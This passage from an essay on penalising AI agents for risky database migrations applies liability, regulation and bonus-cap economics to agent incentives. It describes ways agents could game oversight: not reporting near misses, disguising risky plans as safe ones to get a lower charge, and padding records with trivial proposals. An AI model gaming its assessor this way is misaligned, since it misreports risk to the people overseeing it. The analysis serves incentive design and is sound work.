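Suppose 10 per cent of fast migrations and 1 per cent of slow ones come close to disaster, for instance by starting to overwrite live data, and one in ten of these events becomes a real failure. The company could then apply a penalty of 200 for each dangerous event, whether or not it ends in failure. The average penalty would still be 20 for fast migrations and 2 for slow ones. The plans' average scores, −10 and +4, would differ by two standard errors after about 80 migrations of each kind, compared with about 890 when only failures count. The variance of the fast plan's penalty would fall from 39,600 to 3,600, so the best weight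 on results would reach 0.5 after about 18 proposals instead of 200.

This depends on dangerous events leading to failure equally often under both plans, which is doubtful here because the slow plan includes more checks, and checks turn would-be failures into near misses. If half of the fast plan's dangerous events became failures, its 1 per cent failure rate would imply a dangerous-event rate of only 2 per cent. The average charge would be 4, and the fast plan would score +6 against the slow plan's +4. The company therefore needs enough data from real failures or realistic tests to estimate, for each plan, the share of dangerous events that become failures.

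Penalising near misses also gives agents a reason not to report them. It seems better to collect near misses from logs the agents don't control, and to use them more to correct the assessor's estimates than to penalise individual agents.

### Safety rules and liability together

Hotels have to install sprinklers, and they are also liable if a guest dies in a fire. Such double control is very common, and economists have tried to explain why the law doesn't rely on whichever method is better. The rules in their models are minimum standards rather than charges. For a migration agent, the equivalent would be for the approver to refuse any plan that lacks the required checks, and then for the agent to face a penalty based on the outcome.

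*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers firms that know how much harm they could cause and a regulator that knows only the range. The regulator has to set one standard for all firms, so dangerous firms take too little care and less dangerous ones too much. Under liability, each firm adjusts its care to its own risk, but still takes too little because it might not be sued or might be unable to pay in full.

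In Shavell's numerical example, the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. A regulator acting alone should make every firm spend $86.12 on care. The table shows what happens when liability is also available.

| Firms' assets | Chance of being sued | Better method on its own | Best standard when both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
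| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, using both methods is better than using either alone, and the standard should be lower than under regulation alone. When regulation is the only control, lowering the standard makes every firm less careful. When liability is also in force, the more dangerous firms keep spending more than the standard requires, so a lower standard affects only firms that could do little harm (less than about $13,000 when the standard is $70). In the last row, liability is so weak that no firm does more than the standard requires, so adding it achieves nothing. An outcome penalty with a low cap might similarly add nothing to a list of compulsory checks.

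*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives a different reason for using both. In its model, a firm pays only if a court finds it careless, and it can't predict exactly how much care the court will expect. Extra care makes a finding of fault less likely, which encourages the firm to take too much, but the firm may also escape blame after taking too little. A minimum standard can correct some of the resulting mistakes, and it too should be lower than the level of care that is best for society. An agent under a fault-based penalty would be in the same position if it couldn't predict what its assessor would later call careless.

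Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds both explanations unsatisfactory. In the second model, regulation alone could achieve the best result, so the model doesn't explain why anyone would also use liability. He objects that courts in Shavell's model consistently err by charging only the harm done, although some firms that cause harm are never sued. If courts divided the harm by the chance of being sued, and all firms had equal assets, combining the two methods would never beat using the better one alone.

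Schmitz shows that using a standard and liability together can help when some firms are richer than others. The standard controls the poor firms, which have little to lose from a lawsuit, while liability makes many of the rich ones take more care than the standard requires. If the regulator could set a separate standard for each level of wealth, it would use only one method for each firm. But Schmitz notes that this would be hard to defend in law because it treats rich and poor firms differently. A company doesn't have this difficulty with its agents. It can see how much of its risk budget each agent has left, and could apply the outcome penalty to those with plenty and the risk penalty to those with little.

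However, Schmitz's result is weaker evidence against the mixed penalty, which is mainly useful for agents that have to learn from a run of lucky or unlucky results. Firms in his model already know their own risks exactly.

### Bankers' bonuses

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators restricted bankers' pay both before and after the results of their decisions were known. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a 2013 EU rule that capped the bonuses of key risk-takers at 100 per cent of fixed pay, or 200 per cent if shareholders agreed. British rules also make banks hold back part of a bonus for three to seven years, and allow them to reclaim it for seven to ten years if things go badly wrong. Reclaiming a paid bonus is called clawback, and cutting one before payment is called malus. The comparison with AI agents is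 loose, because a bonus cap limits the reward for success without anyone assessing the risk of a particular trade.

*How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) found in the laboratory that people took more risks when their bonus rose with gains but didn't fall with losses, and that both a cap and malus reduced this risk-taking. A later Bank of England experiment by Harris, Tanaka and Soane, with 253 participants, found the same when pay depended only on a person's own results. The two measures were much less effective when pay depended on beating other people, but making the bonus conditional on the whole team avoiding a loss did reduce risk-taking in that setting.

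Evidence from real banks is much thinner. Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023) reported that no empirical study had clearly identified the cap's effect on how much risk individual bankers take. It did find signs that banks raised fixed pay to make up for lost bonuses. Bank Underground also found some evidence, in data from six large British banks, that the rules on holding back bonuses increased total pay. As late as October 2025, CLS Blue Sky Blog wrote that no empirical evidence showed that pay restrictions were necessary or sufficient for curbing bank risk.

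One reason may be that the rules restrict only part of the contract. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, analyse a bank whose shareholders want too much risk because they expect a state bailout. Delaying the bonus gives more time to discover bad decisions, but it also makes the bonus worth less to the manager. The shareholders can then change the unrestricted parts of the contract, for example by replacing some of the bonus with fixed pay that nobody can reclaim. In the model, a moderate delay reliably improves risk management only if the manager has good offers elsewhere, and a very long delay makes it worse.

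An AI agent can't renegotiate its reward, but the department that uses it might. Suppose a central safety team deducts 20 points for each fast migration, while a department in a hurry sets the agent's credit for finishing. If the department raises the credit for the fast plan from 10 to 25, the agent scores +5 and prefers it to the slow plan again. The safety team's penalty would be correct but wouldn't change the agent's choice. One team therefore has to control both the credit and the penalty, or at least be able to veto changes to either.

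### Charging twice for the same risk

If the company adds a full outcome penalty to a full risk penalty, a proposer can fairly complain that it has been penalised for the risk and then again for the result. The slow plan's average penalty would then be 4, as shown earlier, so the agent would refuse a slow migration worth 3 even though the company would gain 1 from it. The complaint doesn't apply to the mixed penalty, because the charge for the estimate shrinks by the same proportion as the charge for the result grows. It also doesn't apply to a minimum standard combined with liability, because a firm that meets the standard pays no fine.

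The pool can reintroduce double charging. When failures show that past charges were too low, the company should raise charges for future plans only to the correct level. If it raises them further to make up for past undercharging, agents will turn down migrations that are worth doing.

The company also needs to set the weight *w* before anything fails. If a manager can choose it after losing a database, she will be tempted to choose a high value, and after a success she may not think about it at all. This outcome bias would make the average penalty too high even if every estimate was correct.

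### Gaming the pool

Pooling works only if the proposals in a pool are comparable, and agents gain by getting risky plans into a safe pool. Suppose 900 slow plans and 100 fast plans are all labelled "slow". About 1.9 will fail (0.19 per cent), so a charge based on the pool's record would be 3.8 for each plan. An agent with a disguised fast plan would score +6.2, while an honest agent with a slow plan would score only +2.2. As more agents disguised fast plans, the charge would rise for everyone, including agents that still proposed slow ones. The assessor, or a program that inspects the commands, should therefore decide which pool a proposal belongs to.

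An agent could also improve its record by adding trivial proposals. If the company counts failures per proposal, an agent that submits 100 harmless file renamings along with 100 migrations halves its apparent failure rate. Insurers avoid a similar problem with fleets by measuring losses per vehicle per year. A company could likewise divide the harm an agent has caused by the value of the data it has handled.

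Finally, an agent with a bad record could get a clean one if its operator replaced it with a copy under a new name. The Canadian insurers in Bailey and Simon's data put newly licensed drivers in the same category as those who had just had an accident, and both had to go years without an accident to earn a discount. A company could likewise start every new agent on the highest charge, though a good agent would then be overcharged until it had built up a record.
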